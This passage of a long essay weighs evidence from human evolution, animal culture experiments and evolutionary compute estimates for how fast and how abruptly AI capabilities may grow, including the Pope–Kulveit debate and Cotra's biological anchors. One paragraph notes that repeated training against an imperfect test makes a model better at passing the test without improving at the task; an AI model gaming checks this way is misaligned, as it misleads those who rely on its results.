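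One reader objected that this misses the point of the argument, which is that natural selection was selecting for something other than technology, while even rather unimaginative developers will keep the systems that are more useful. Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which breeders choose, in each generation, the monkeys that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. The reader expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than human evolution was, and Ngo was slightly inclined to disagree. Nobody can run the experiment, but AI development is more like this breeding than like the evolution of wild chimpanzees, so Christiano's objection weakens any direct inference from the human leap to a leap in AI.

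### Why brains stopped growing

The ceiling argument begins with the last two rows of the table of skulls. Average brain volume fell from 1,499 ml in the late Ice Age to 1,330 ml today, a drop of about 11 percent. Tattersall and colleagues give 12.7 percent because they divide the difference by the smaller number. They think that brains shrank because people began to think in symbols, probably when they invented language, and that this took less brain tissue than the older way of thinking.

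If Tattersall and colleagues are right, the budget argument leads to the opposite conclusion for recent history. The brain shrank after a better algorithm, symbolic thought, arrived, which would mean that extra brain tissue was no longer worth maintaining. Yudkowsky allows that returns may have levelled off recently. However, Tattersall and colleagues date symbolic thought to about 100,000 years ago, and their large skulls come from the Upper Palaeolithic, which began roughly 50,000 years later. Brains therefore stayed large long after the change that supposedly shrank them. The decline is also uncertain, since the older average comes from only 29 skulls. Hubbe and Harvati also found smaller skulls in recent people, but their size data for the *H. sapiens* lineage fitted fluctuation around a stable average better than a lasting trend.

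Whether brains shrank or merely stopped growing, several physical limits of the body could explain it. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 97 watts, of which the brain uses roughly 20. In the figures González-Forero uses, a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of most other tissue. Doubling the brain would require about a fifth more food every day, including during famines.

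Data centres can draw far more power than a forager's food could provide. One that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million human brains. Power still limits AI developers, though in a different way. They need power stations, grid connections and cooling, which can take years to build, and they have to pay for electricity without knowing whether revenue from an improved model will cover the cost.

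Computers don't face the limit that birth places on human brain size. The width of the birth canal would be enough to explain why nobody has a brain three times the usual size, but it is less convincing as the reason growth stopped where it did. Yudkowsky notes that many people with larger heads than average were born safely, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people.

A large brain also takes a long time to grow. In González-Forero's simulation, females with larger brains grew more slowly and became fertile later. Each additional year of childhood raises the chance that a person will die before having children, and every child has to learn almost everything from scratch. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, but developers can then copy the trained model without repeating the training.

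Signals in the brain are slow. A neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing, and Yudkowsky estimates that the brain usually takes no more than about 100 steps a second. A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, which is as long as one to two of those steps. In a brain twice as wide, the same trip would take twice as long unless the fibres were thicker, and thicker fibres take up more space.

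Computers are far faster than brains, but communication delay is a larger problem for them relative to their speed. Light in an optical fibre needs about a microsecond to cross a 200-metre building, and a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second completes 2,000 cycles in that time. Between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, the delay is about 10 million cycles. Engineers can arrange the work so that distant chips rarely wait for each other, but some tasks are hard to divide this way.

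A limit on brain size does not necessarily limit intelligence. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood illness or poor nutrition could account for part of that. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than most scientists, yet his brain was not even twice the normal size. Selection could have continued to improve the brain's wiring after its volume stopped changing, and skulls would show very little of this.

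Some human weaknesses also clearly don't reflect limits on what is possible. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even with around a hundred trillion connections between their neurons. A pocket calculator does it almost instantly using very little power. Arithmetic is an easy case because our ancestors' survival didn't depend on it. Human brains may be much closer to the best possible performance in abilities that selection refined for hundreds of millions of years, such as vision and movement, but we can't determine how close from the size of fossil skulls.

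## Cumulative culture and the speed of human progress

Human capabilities rose most after human brains had stopped evolving to be larger. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for about 96 percent of that time everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began around 12,000 years ago, separately in about six regions, and writing came more than 6,000 years after that. A child of hunter-gatherers who goes to school can become an engineer, so most of the difference between a hunter-gatherer and an engineer must come from what each learned, although the brain's wiring may have kept changing in ways that skulls don't show.

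The usual explanation for the speed of human progress is cumulative culture, learned knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no one could have invented it alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as examples. If larger brains caused this rapid progress, making an AI system modestly larger might cause a similar jump. If culture caused it, language models already have much of what made the difference, because they train on what people wrote down.

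### How knowledge accumulates

Accumulation depends on accurate copying. Suppose that a skill has 20 steps, that learners copy each step correctly 94 percent of the time, and that one mistake ruins the result. About 29 percent of learners acquire the whole skill. If each expert has three learners in a lifetime, each produces an average of 0.87 new experts, and the skill dies out. At 95 percent accuracy, the average is 1.08, and the skill spreads. A slight improvement in copying can therefore determine whether a population keeps a complex skill.

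Learners also have to copy the right things, but they can do this without understanding them, by imitating whoever gets the best results. Even then, improvement eventually stops. Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, describes chimpanzees that bite branches into crude spears. Better biting could sharpen the points only up to a limit, because teeth crush and dampen the wood. To go further, the chimpanzees would have to exploit another natural phenomenon, such as the hardness of a stone edge.

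### Toddlers and apes

If humans were more intelligent than apes in every way, small children should do better than apes on every kind of test. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The tests included physical tasks, such as keeping track of hidden food or reaching it with a stick, and social tasks, such as following a person's gaze or solving a puzzle after watching someone else do it.

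Children and chimpanzees each got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 percent and both kinds of ape scored between 33 and 36 percent. Chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a specialised set of social skills that appears early and lets children learn what their group knows. On this view, much of adult intelligence results from that learning.

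The results fit this idea well but don't prove it. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children had many years of development left, so humans may also have an advantage in physical reasoning that appears later. A human ran all the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, especially on the social tasks. The children had also been using language for about a year, so they had already started to benefit from culture.

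### Paper planes and population size

Psychologists have produced cumulative improvement in the laboratory. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes experiments by Caldwell and Millen in which volunteers built paper planes or towers of spaghetti and modelling clay while newcomers gradually replaced earlier members. Performance improved over successive attempts, although everyone had the same amount of time. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, teaching and language make such improvement more likely, but it can happen even when nobody accurately understands why a design works.

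These tasks are easy enough for one person to master, so they don't show that culture can exceed what an individual could invent. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 543 students. Some built eight paper planes in a row on their own. Others worked in chains of eight generations, where each student built one plane after studying one, two or four planes from the generation before. The solo builders' planes flew 1.38 metres further by the end, compared with a gain of 1.21 metres in the chains where students studied one plane. The chains where they studied two or four showed no reliable improvement.

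This was surprising because many researchers expect larger populations to accumulate more knowledge, since they have more inventors, more experts to learn from, and less risk that a skill will disappear when one person dies. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used this idea to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Fay and colleagues cite a later review that disputes this loss, finding that Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but made more complex things, including canoes.

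Other evidence is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools. But better tools can also feed more people, so the tools could have made the groups larger instead. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, think the available data are too few and too unrepresentative to show whether technology generally becomes more complex over generations.

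Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes were too much for the students to keep in mind. In earlier experiments where larger groups did better, participants could pick out the most successful example and ignore the rest. Extra people probably help when learners can find the best ideas among many. The same should be true of extra copies of an AI system, although a computer can compare far more than four designs at once.

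### Animals that learn what they did not invent

Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged the view, held by many researchers until recently, that only humans can learn from others a behaviour too complex to discover alone.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even bees trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the researchers temporarily added a reward for doing so. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging next to a demonstrator, without the extra reward.

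All five bees that learned to open the box had followed demonstrators that squeezed between the two tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees paired with demonstrators that pushed the tabs separately learned to open it. So the successful bees may have learned because following closely led them through the same movement, rather than by imitating what they saw. Bridges and colleagues also can't rule out that one bee in a million would open the box on its own.

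van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut to release food. Nobody managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned from watching, each after seeing at least nine successes. Watching was often not enough, though. One chimpanzee, Renate, saw 406 successes and never learned.

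Three months is a small part of a chimpanzee's life, so some of them might eventually have figured out the machine alone. Neither experiment shows accumulation, because humans designed the solution and taught it to the first animal. But both show that humans are not the only animals that can learn more than they can easily invent.

There is also evidence that culture accumulates in wild animals. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying can explain human success, because other species have both. They think human culture is special because it can keep producing new kinds of things. Elaborating a whale song doesn't do this, because the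 result is still a song.

### Pope's argument against a sharp left turn

Quintin Pope's 2023 argument uses culture to explain why human progress sped up so suddenly, and why AI progress need not do the same:

1. A brain learns much faster than natural selection changes genes.
2. In most species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so this speed adds little from one generation to the next.
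3. Once humans could pass on a growing body of knowledge, learning within lifetimes began to add up. Progress jumped from the speed of genes towards the speed of brains.
4. AI training has no comparable loss. Each step of gradient descent builds on the last, and developers put most of their computation into one large run.
5. The human jump is therefore no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI.

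Pope estimates the size of the human jump by assuming that the brain updates twice a second for 20 years, or 1.2 billion times per generation. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, about 120,000 updates remain for each round of selection. Rounding down, Pope estimates that culture accumulates learning 100,000 times faster than genes do.

Only the length of a generation is based on anything measurable. Two updates a second is a deliberately low guess, and Pope chose one part in 10,000 for the sake of argument. The calculation also assumes that a brain update adds about as much information as a whole generation of selection. Under the bound Hledík and colleagues proved, selection could in principle gain 600 bits per generation in a population of 10,000. If a brain update stored one bit, culture would be only about 200 times as fast. On the other hand, Pope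 counts only one brain in a population of thousands, though those brains mostly learn the same things. Culture has clearly outpaced genes in the last 10,000 years, but the figure of 100,000 deserves little confidence.

One objection is that developers often train new models from scratch, discarding what the old ones learned. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If each used ten times as much, reusing the computation from every earlier model would add only about 11 percent to the newest model's total.

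Pope thinks AI could jump in capability for the same reason humans did only if a developer gave an inner learning process billions of times more computation than the outer process that shapes it, and then deleted each inner learner soon afterwards. One well-known method of training with an inner and an outer loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

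Pope does not conclude that AI progress will be slow, since AI systems could speed up AI research or collect new training data for themselves. But Pope doubts that either would suddenly improve performance in every field at once, because humans became versatile by gradually widening the range of things they could learn from each other.

### Whether we know what caused the human jump

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects that animals were not losing nearly everything they learned. They pass information to their young through teaching, imitation, chemical signals, the microbes they carry, and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. These channels are useful and evolved many times, so it would be odd if animals could have benefited hugely from transmitting more information but never did. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action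 and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10 percent of neurons in some regions of the monkey brain. Kulveit takes this as a sign of a large capacity for imitation, although a neuron firing when a monkey sees an action doesn't show that the monkey can copy it.

In Kulveit's alternative account, human ancestors already had enough capacity to pass on what they learned, and used it as far as it was worthwhile. Some other change then caused the jump. Perhaps ideas began to spread from person to person faster than people forgot them, or perhaps symbolic language allowed existing channels to carry much more useful information. Today's children are exceptionally good at absorbing culture, but that could be a result of the jump, because thousands of generations have since lived in societies where this ability was an advantage. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more docile than wolves,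 but their wolf ancestors did not need to be that docile for domestication to begin.

The cause matters because some causes would be more abrupt than others. Kulveit imagines a world in which anyone who recites a particular 128-bit string gains a large advantage. Our ancestors could have been easily able to transmit the string and still taken a very long time to find it. If the missing piece in human evolution was similarly small, AI development might also be one small discovery away from a jump in capability. We don't know that it was, but Kulveit argues that we can't rule it out.

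Pope answers that animals were already passing on as much as their means of transmission allowed. If every chimpanzee mother teaches her young to fish for termites, each generation gets the same head start, so later generations are no better at it than earlier ones. Humans were different because the amount they passed on kept growing. Kulveit replies that animals could transmit more than they do, so something other than capacity must be holding them back.

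The chimpanzee experiment gives Kulveit some support. Fourteen chimpanzees learned a new multi-step skill from others, so they were able to copy more than they normally do. But most of the group failed, and a long chain of such learners would soon lose anything complicated. Pope could reasonably say that their copying was too unreliable for knowledge to build up.

Pope's account also doesn't explain why people lived as foragers for more than 280,000 years if culture is so much faster than genes. Small populations may have been part of the reason, since larger populations have more inventors and inventions can in turn support more people. But the evidence on population size is too mixed to settle this.

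In a later exchange, Pope accepted that many other conditions were probably necessary and made a weaker claim: that human capabilities jumped because people could suddenly draw on an enormous unused resource, and that AI training has no unused resource of that size. Kulveit thinks this version is more likely to be true but harder to apply to AI, because almost anything could count as a resource. He also thinks that AI systems waste much of what they could learn. For example, GPT-4, a model from 2023, didn't retain new things a person explained to it once the conversation ended.

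### Whether an explained jump is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects on different grounds that even if Pope is right about the cause, knowing how something happened doesn't stop it from being evidence. Otherwise we would have to discard most historical comparisons, since their causes rarely match exactly. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, he argues, we would surely take that as a sign that AI progress will be steady too, so the jump that actually happened must count at least a little in the other direction.

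Pope replied that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Culture would have caused the jump in human capabilities whether or not learning systems generally tend to make such jumps, so the jump is almost no evidence about that tendency. Pope considers Mowshowitz's slow history close to impossible and says it would have overturned nearly everything Pope believes about how learning systems improve.

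Both positions make sense. Mowshowitz is right that the human jump is some evidence of a general tendency to jump, but it is strong evidence only if Kulveit is right that we don't understand the cause. Suppose someone gives even odds to such a tendency and thinks it would have made the human jump certain. If culture alone had a 90 percent chance of causing the jump even without the tendency, the jump raises the probability of the tendency from 50 to 53 percent. If culture alone had only a 50 percent chance, the probability rises to 67 percent.

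Mowshowitz also sees more resemblance between AI and human culture than Pope does. An AI that gathers data to train its successor is doing something like what people do when they write textbooks for their children. Pope agrees that the two are moderately similar but says that similarity is the wrong thing to measure. Pope thinks forecasters should model how AI development works and use human history only to adjust the parts that both processes share.

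### A change that happens only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding uses culture to argue against the common view that future AI will be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. He attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to symbolic language, which lets humans build theories, and to technology that each generation improves. Each was a step from nothing to something, which a species can take only once. A better theory of planetary motion might make slightly more accurate predictions, but that is a small step compared with going from no physics to physics.

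Vinding adds that these leaps took place mostly between early humans and people today, and that they came through culture rather than a change inside one brain. We therefore shouldn't expect a change inside one machine to produce something comparable. A language model also can't repeat the step from no culture to culture, because it starts with human culture.

This is a good reason to doubt predictions that rely on the chimpanzee comparison alone, but a weaker reason to expect modest gains. A chimpanzee could not have listed language among the steps it was missing, and we may be equally unable to name the steps still ahead of us. Gains that are only a matter of degree can also be enormous. Farmers a few centuries ago already had language and improving tools, but they could not have defended themselves against a modern army.

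Vinding's example from chess has a similar weakness. The difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A beginner might have a rating of 300, and the highest any human has reached is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would be worth only about 3,600, so the best human is closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers also needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion. But chess has fixed rules and a best possible result, and strong players can often force a draw, which limits how high ratings can go. Mathematics and engineering have no such limit. Claude started from human culture and still helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after the problem had been open since 1859.

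### How AI systems keep and share what they learn

AI systems have advantages over human culture that Vinding's argument leaves out. A computer copies a trained model exactly, so a skill with 20 steps is unchanged after a thousand rounds of copying. A child needs about two decades to learn what an educated adult knows, while a new copy of a model has all of its abilities as soon as it starts to run.

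Training can also merge what many copies of a model learn, which brains can't do. Thousands of chips each run the same model on different examples, average the gradients, and apply the same update to every copy. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3 billion words in 70 years. A model that trains on 10 trillion words processes more than 3,000 times as much, and all of it is used to update one set of parameters.

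Exact copying doesn't produce the variety that culture also needs. A thousand copies of one model will tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, needed its archive of different agents. Developers can create variety by training models differently or giving copies different instructions, but they have to do it on purpose.

What a system learns after training is easier to lose. In the usual arrangement in 2026, a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, and anything it works out in a session exists only as text that the model can read during that session. Several routes can preserve some of it:

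| Source of learning | Where it is stored | Who can use it later |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Parameters | Every copy of the model |
| A single session | Text the model is currently reading | Nobody, unless software saves it |
| Saved notes, code and files | Storage outside the model | Any later session with access |
| Records chosen for further training | Parameters of an updated or new model | Every copy of that model |

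Kulveit's complaint about GPT-4 therefore applies less to systems that save notes and read them in later sessions. Some research systems, such as Group-Evolving Agents, also let agents share experience across lineages. But notes are a limited substitute for practice, because the model has to reread them each time and a written tip seldom conveys everything a person would learn by doing a job for months.

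Pope's claim that AI has no comparable loss is fair for training but too strong for what happens afterwards. A model that processed a trillion words a day across all its users would process as much text in ten days as a 10-trillion-word training set contains. Much of that text is repetitive, mistaken or private, so the useful part is far smaller. Still, agents discover which methods work on real tasks, and a lot of that knowledge disappears.

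Developers can recover some of it with a procedure that Pope describes. The model produces many attempts, a test picks out the best ones, and the developers train the model on those and repeat. This resembles the way people copy whoever gets the best results. The procedure works very well for chess and mathematical proofs, where a computer can reliably tell good attempts from bad. In most other fields the test is imperfect, and after enough rounds the model gets better at passing the test without getting better at the task.

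Better retention would therefore probably bring the largest gains where results are easy to check. It is less likely to cause a jump like the human one, because AI developers already preserve much of what their systems learn, whereas our ancestors started with very little. An efficient way to turn each day's experience into lasting skill could still speed up progress considerably. We can't estimate the speedup from human history, because nobody knows how much useful knowledge current systems lose.

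## Counting the computation that evolution used

Human history doesn't give a figure for how fast AI will improve, but some forecasters have tried to get a different figure from evolution: the most computation that anyone should need to reach human-level intelligence. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Between the first neurons and the first humans, the nervous systems of all animals performed some total amount of computation.
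2. That was enough for natural selection to find the human brain.
3. Someone with the same amount of computation could, at worst, repeat evolution's search inside a computer. Any better method would need less.

The total is an upper bound, so it could be correct even if the real requirement were a trillion times lower. It would be too low only if the count left out something the search needed, or if evolution got lucky in a way that a repeat probably would not.

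### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom begin with insects, of which about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. They give each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

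The next input is the arithmetic needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail matters:

| Type of model | FLOPS per neuron |
|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 |
| Realistic model of the neuron's electrical behaviour | 1.2 million |
| The same, with each neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ |

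Finally, Shulman and Bostrom imagine a computer that simulates a billion years of evolution in one year, and so runs a billion times faster than nature did. Multiplying 10²⁵ neurons by 10⁹ and by 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOPS per neuron gives a range of 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. They give 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Their lower figure is about 1,000 times too low for their inputs, and is probably a mistake.

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough, and the corrected figure fits that conclusion better than the published one. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach about 10³¹ FLOPS in a century, which is just enough for the published low end but short of the corrected 10³⁴ by a factor of 1,000.

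These figures are speeds, whereas AI researchers measure training runs by total computation. Multiplying the corrected range by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The total doesn't depend on the choice of one year, because a computer that took ten years could be a tenth as fast.

### Cotra's benchmarks

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI is, roughly, AI that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. Cotra used six benchmarks. Three began with the brain's processing speed and used trends in neural networks to estimate the training required. Their central estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and Cotra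 gave them 65 percent of the probability in total. The other three were based on evolution, a human lifetime and the genome.

Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over the past 600 million years was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

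Cotra's estimate is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, partly by coincidence. They counted insect neurons and Cotra counted nematodes, but 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second each give the same total per second as Cotra's nematodes. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP as an alternative upper bound. It uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information and so limits how much computation a given supply of energy allows.

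The lifetime benchmark is the simplest. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a person takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then raised the central estimate about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, because AI systems learned far less efficiently than people. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text that trained GPT-3, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution.

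The genome benchmark treats the genome as the model that evolution trained. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, so Cotra assumed a model with 750 million parameters that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the speed assumed for the brain. Selection acts on a genome through the outcome of a whole life, so each training example would cover about five years of experience on average. Cotra took the number of examples from scaling laws. Training would take about 10³³ FLOP with one example per parameter and about 10³⁴ with ten.

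Cotra gave the evolution and genome benchmarks 10 percent weight each and the lifetime benchmark 5 percent. The main evidence against the lifetime benchmark was that it implied companies could already afford to train transformative AI, and none had. The genome benchmark implied that about $2.25 million would pay for a system that learns new video games as well as a person does, yet nobody had built one. Cotra gave another 10 percent to the possibility that 2020 methods would need more computation than evolution used, and so did not treat the evolution benchmark as a certain upper bound.

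### Training runs in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed Grok 4 in 2026 as the largest training run it knew of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed nearly 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 million times as many as GPT-1 in 2018. This newer figure comes from a New York Times article of 15 October that used Epoch's estimates.

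| Computation | Total FLOP | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain over 32 years | 10²⁴ | A thousandth |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | Just under 10²⁷ | – |
| Lifetime benchmark after Cotra's adjustment | 10²⁷ | About the same |
| Genome benchmark | 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 1 to 10 million times as much |
| Evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion times as much |
| Evolution, by Shulman and Bostrom's corrected estimate | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ times as much |

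The largest known training run is therefore 14 orders of magnitude smaller than Cotra's total for evolution. At 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the animals in Cotra's estimate would take less than two minutes to do as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training used.

Evolution's total includes its failures, so comparing it with one training run is not quite fair. Epoch AI points out that the final run is only the last step of a long search, in which companies test ideas at smaller scales and train models that they never release. But including that search hardly narrows the gap. The largest data centre known to Epoch has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Devoted entirely to that search for a year, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At that rate, it would need more than four trillion years to reach 10⁴¹.

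### How loose the bound was

AI has reached expert level at some kinds of intellectual work with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes systems that could already complete tasks that take people hours and were close to managing a full day's work. Then, in November, an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Even if that model used a hundred times as much computation as any known training run, evolution used a trillion times more than the model did.

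AI had not matched people at everything, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff in a test that same month. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. So we can't yet say how much computation is enough for human-level performance on all tasks, but research mathematics clearly required far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

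Language models trained on text that human brains produced, so we can add those brains' computation to the models' total. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 10²⁴ FLOP each, their brains performed about 10³⁵ FLOP, only a millionth of evolution's total. Historically, AI does depend on the full 10⁴¹ FLOP, because evolution had to produce those brains before anyone could write. But the bound was meant to show how much computation developers would need, and they don't have to repeat evolution's computation because they already have the text.

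Cotra's forecast put the most likely date for transformative AI around 2050, which now looks too late to most forecasters. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the evolution benchmark did not cause this error, since dropping every benchmark except one based on the human brain and tasks of hours to days barely changes the result. (The retrospective gives the evolution benchmark as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10⁴¹.) The main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but from 2020 to 2025 their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Together with the growth in computing power, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later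 version of the model in 2025, the forecast moved to 2030.

Better algorithms also complicate the comparison with current training runs. Cotra's benchmarks estimate the computation that training would take with 2020 methods. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, 10²⁷ FLOP can now achieve what would have taken 7 × 10²⁹ in 2020. The gap to the evolution benchmark would still be about 11 orders of magnitude.

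### Objections to the count

The true requirement may be much lower, because evolution mostly selected for traits other than intelligence, and selection is inefficient even when it favours intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer who avoided this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applying those reductions to the corrected range gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. The lowest figure is less than OpenAI used for GPT-1, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. The range is too wide for a developer to judge whether human-level AI is affordable.

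Other considerations imply that the bound is too low. Shulman and Bostrom's totals and Cotra's cover only nervous systems, but animals also needed bodies and a world to live in, which a simulation would have to compute too. If simulating an animal's surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as simulating its neurons, Cotra's total would rise to 10⁴⁴. Simulating every atom would be infeasible. Cotra also notes that the earliest animals had so few neurons that simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. But Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. They suggest an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning directly, and add that a good test of an animal's abilities could be much shorter than its life.

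Language models have largely avoided this problem because they train on text instead of in a simulated world. That helps explain how they got so far with so little computation, but it doesn't fix the bound, which is supposed to hold even if copying evolution is the only way to succeed. In that case, the computation needed to simulate the environment would have to be counted.

The estimate also assumes that evolution on one planet was enough to produce intelligence. If only one in a million planets with animals would produce it, repeating the search would take about a million times as much computation on average, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP by Cotra's count.

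Yudkowsky rejects the method itself. He thinks different ways of building a mind use computation so differently that the amount one needed reveals little about how much another needs. For example, a FLOP spent on gradient descent usually achieves far more than one spent on testing random mutations. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this to aeroplanes, which people learned to build between 1900 and 1920 for reasons that a trend in some measured input would not have captured.

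*Bio Anchors* adds that Yudkowsky reluctantly suggested a range. He thought Moravec's early forecasts had failed because they ignored the computation needed for training, and that the right benchmark for training was somewhere between the computation used by evolution and that used in a human childhood. Cotra's estimates of these two amounts differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so the range constrains forecasts very little, as Yudkowsky would presumably agree.

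Only part of his criticism has held up. No new approach had replaced neural networks by 2026, and AI improved largely because developers used more computation, much as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2050, because researchers would look for a better method if the current one proved too slow. He seems to have been closer than Cotra on timing. His point about methods counts against using evolution's total as an estimate of what AI will need, but not against using it as an upper bound, since a better method can only reduce the computation needed.

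### What an upper bound leaves open

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but still finds it useful because he treats its benchmarks as limits on the plausible answers. He makes this case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. An upper bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP was informative for someone in 2012 or 2020 who doubted that any amount of computation would produce a mind, if they accepted its assumptions. By late 2026, progress in AI had settled much of that question directly.

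The bound applies only to the computation needed to reach human-level intelligence, which is the level evolution had reached when people began counting the computation it used. The total would be the same whether the next improvement of equal size needed 1 percent more computation or a million times more, so we can't use the bound to estimate how much computation further gains would require.

We also can't infer how much computation it would take to go beyond human intelligence from how much evolution used to get from apes to humans. Suppose that 100,000 hominins were alive at any time in the 6 million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, and that each brain performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Together they performed about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, less than a millionth of evolution's total. That small share doesn't show that either step takes little computation, because those hominins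 started with brains that had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and much of the later gain came from culture. How quickly AI improves beyond the human level will depend on how fast developers can add computation and how much each addition helps, and we can't estimate either from evolution's total.

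## How AI progress compares with the evolutionary predictions

AI systems have now improved enough that we can test some of the evolutionary arguments against their record. A successful prediction is better evidence if someone made it before the outcome was clear, because an explanation given afterwards can fit almost any outcome.

### Old skills and new ones

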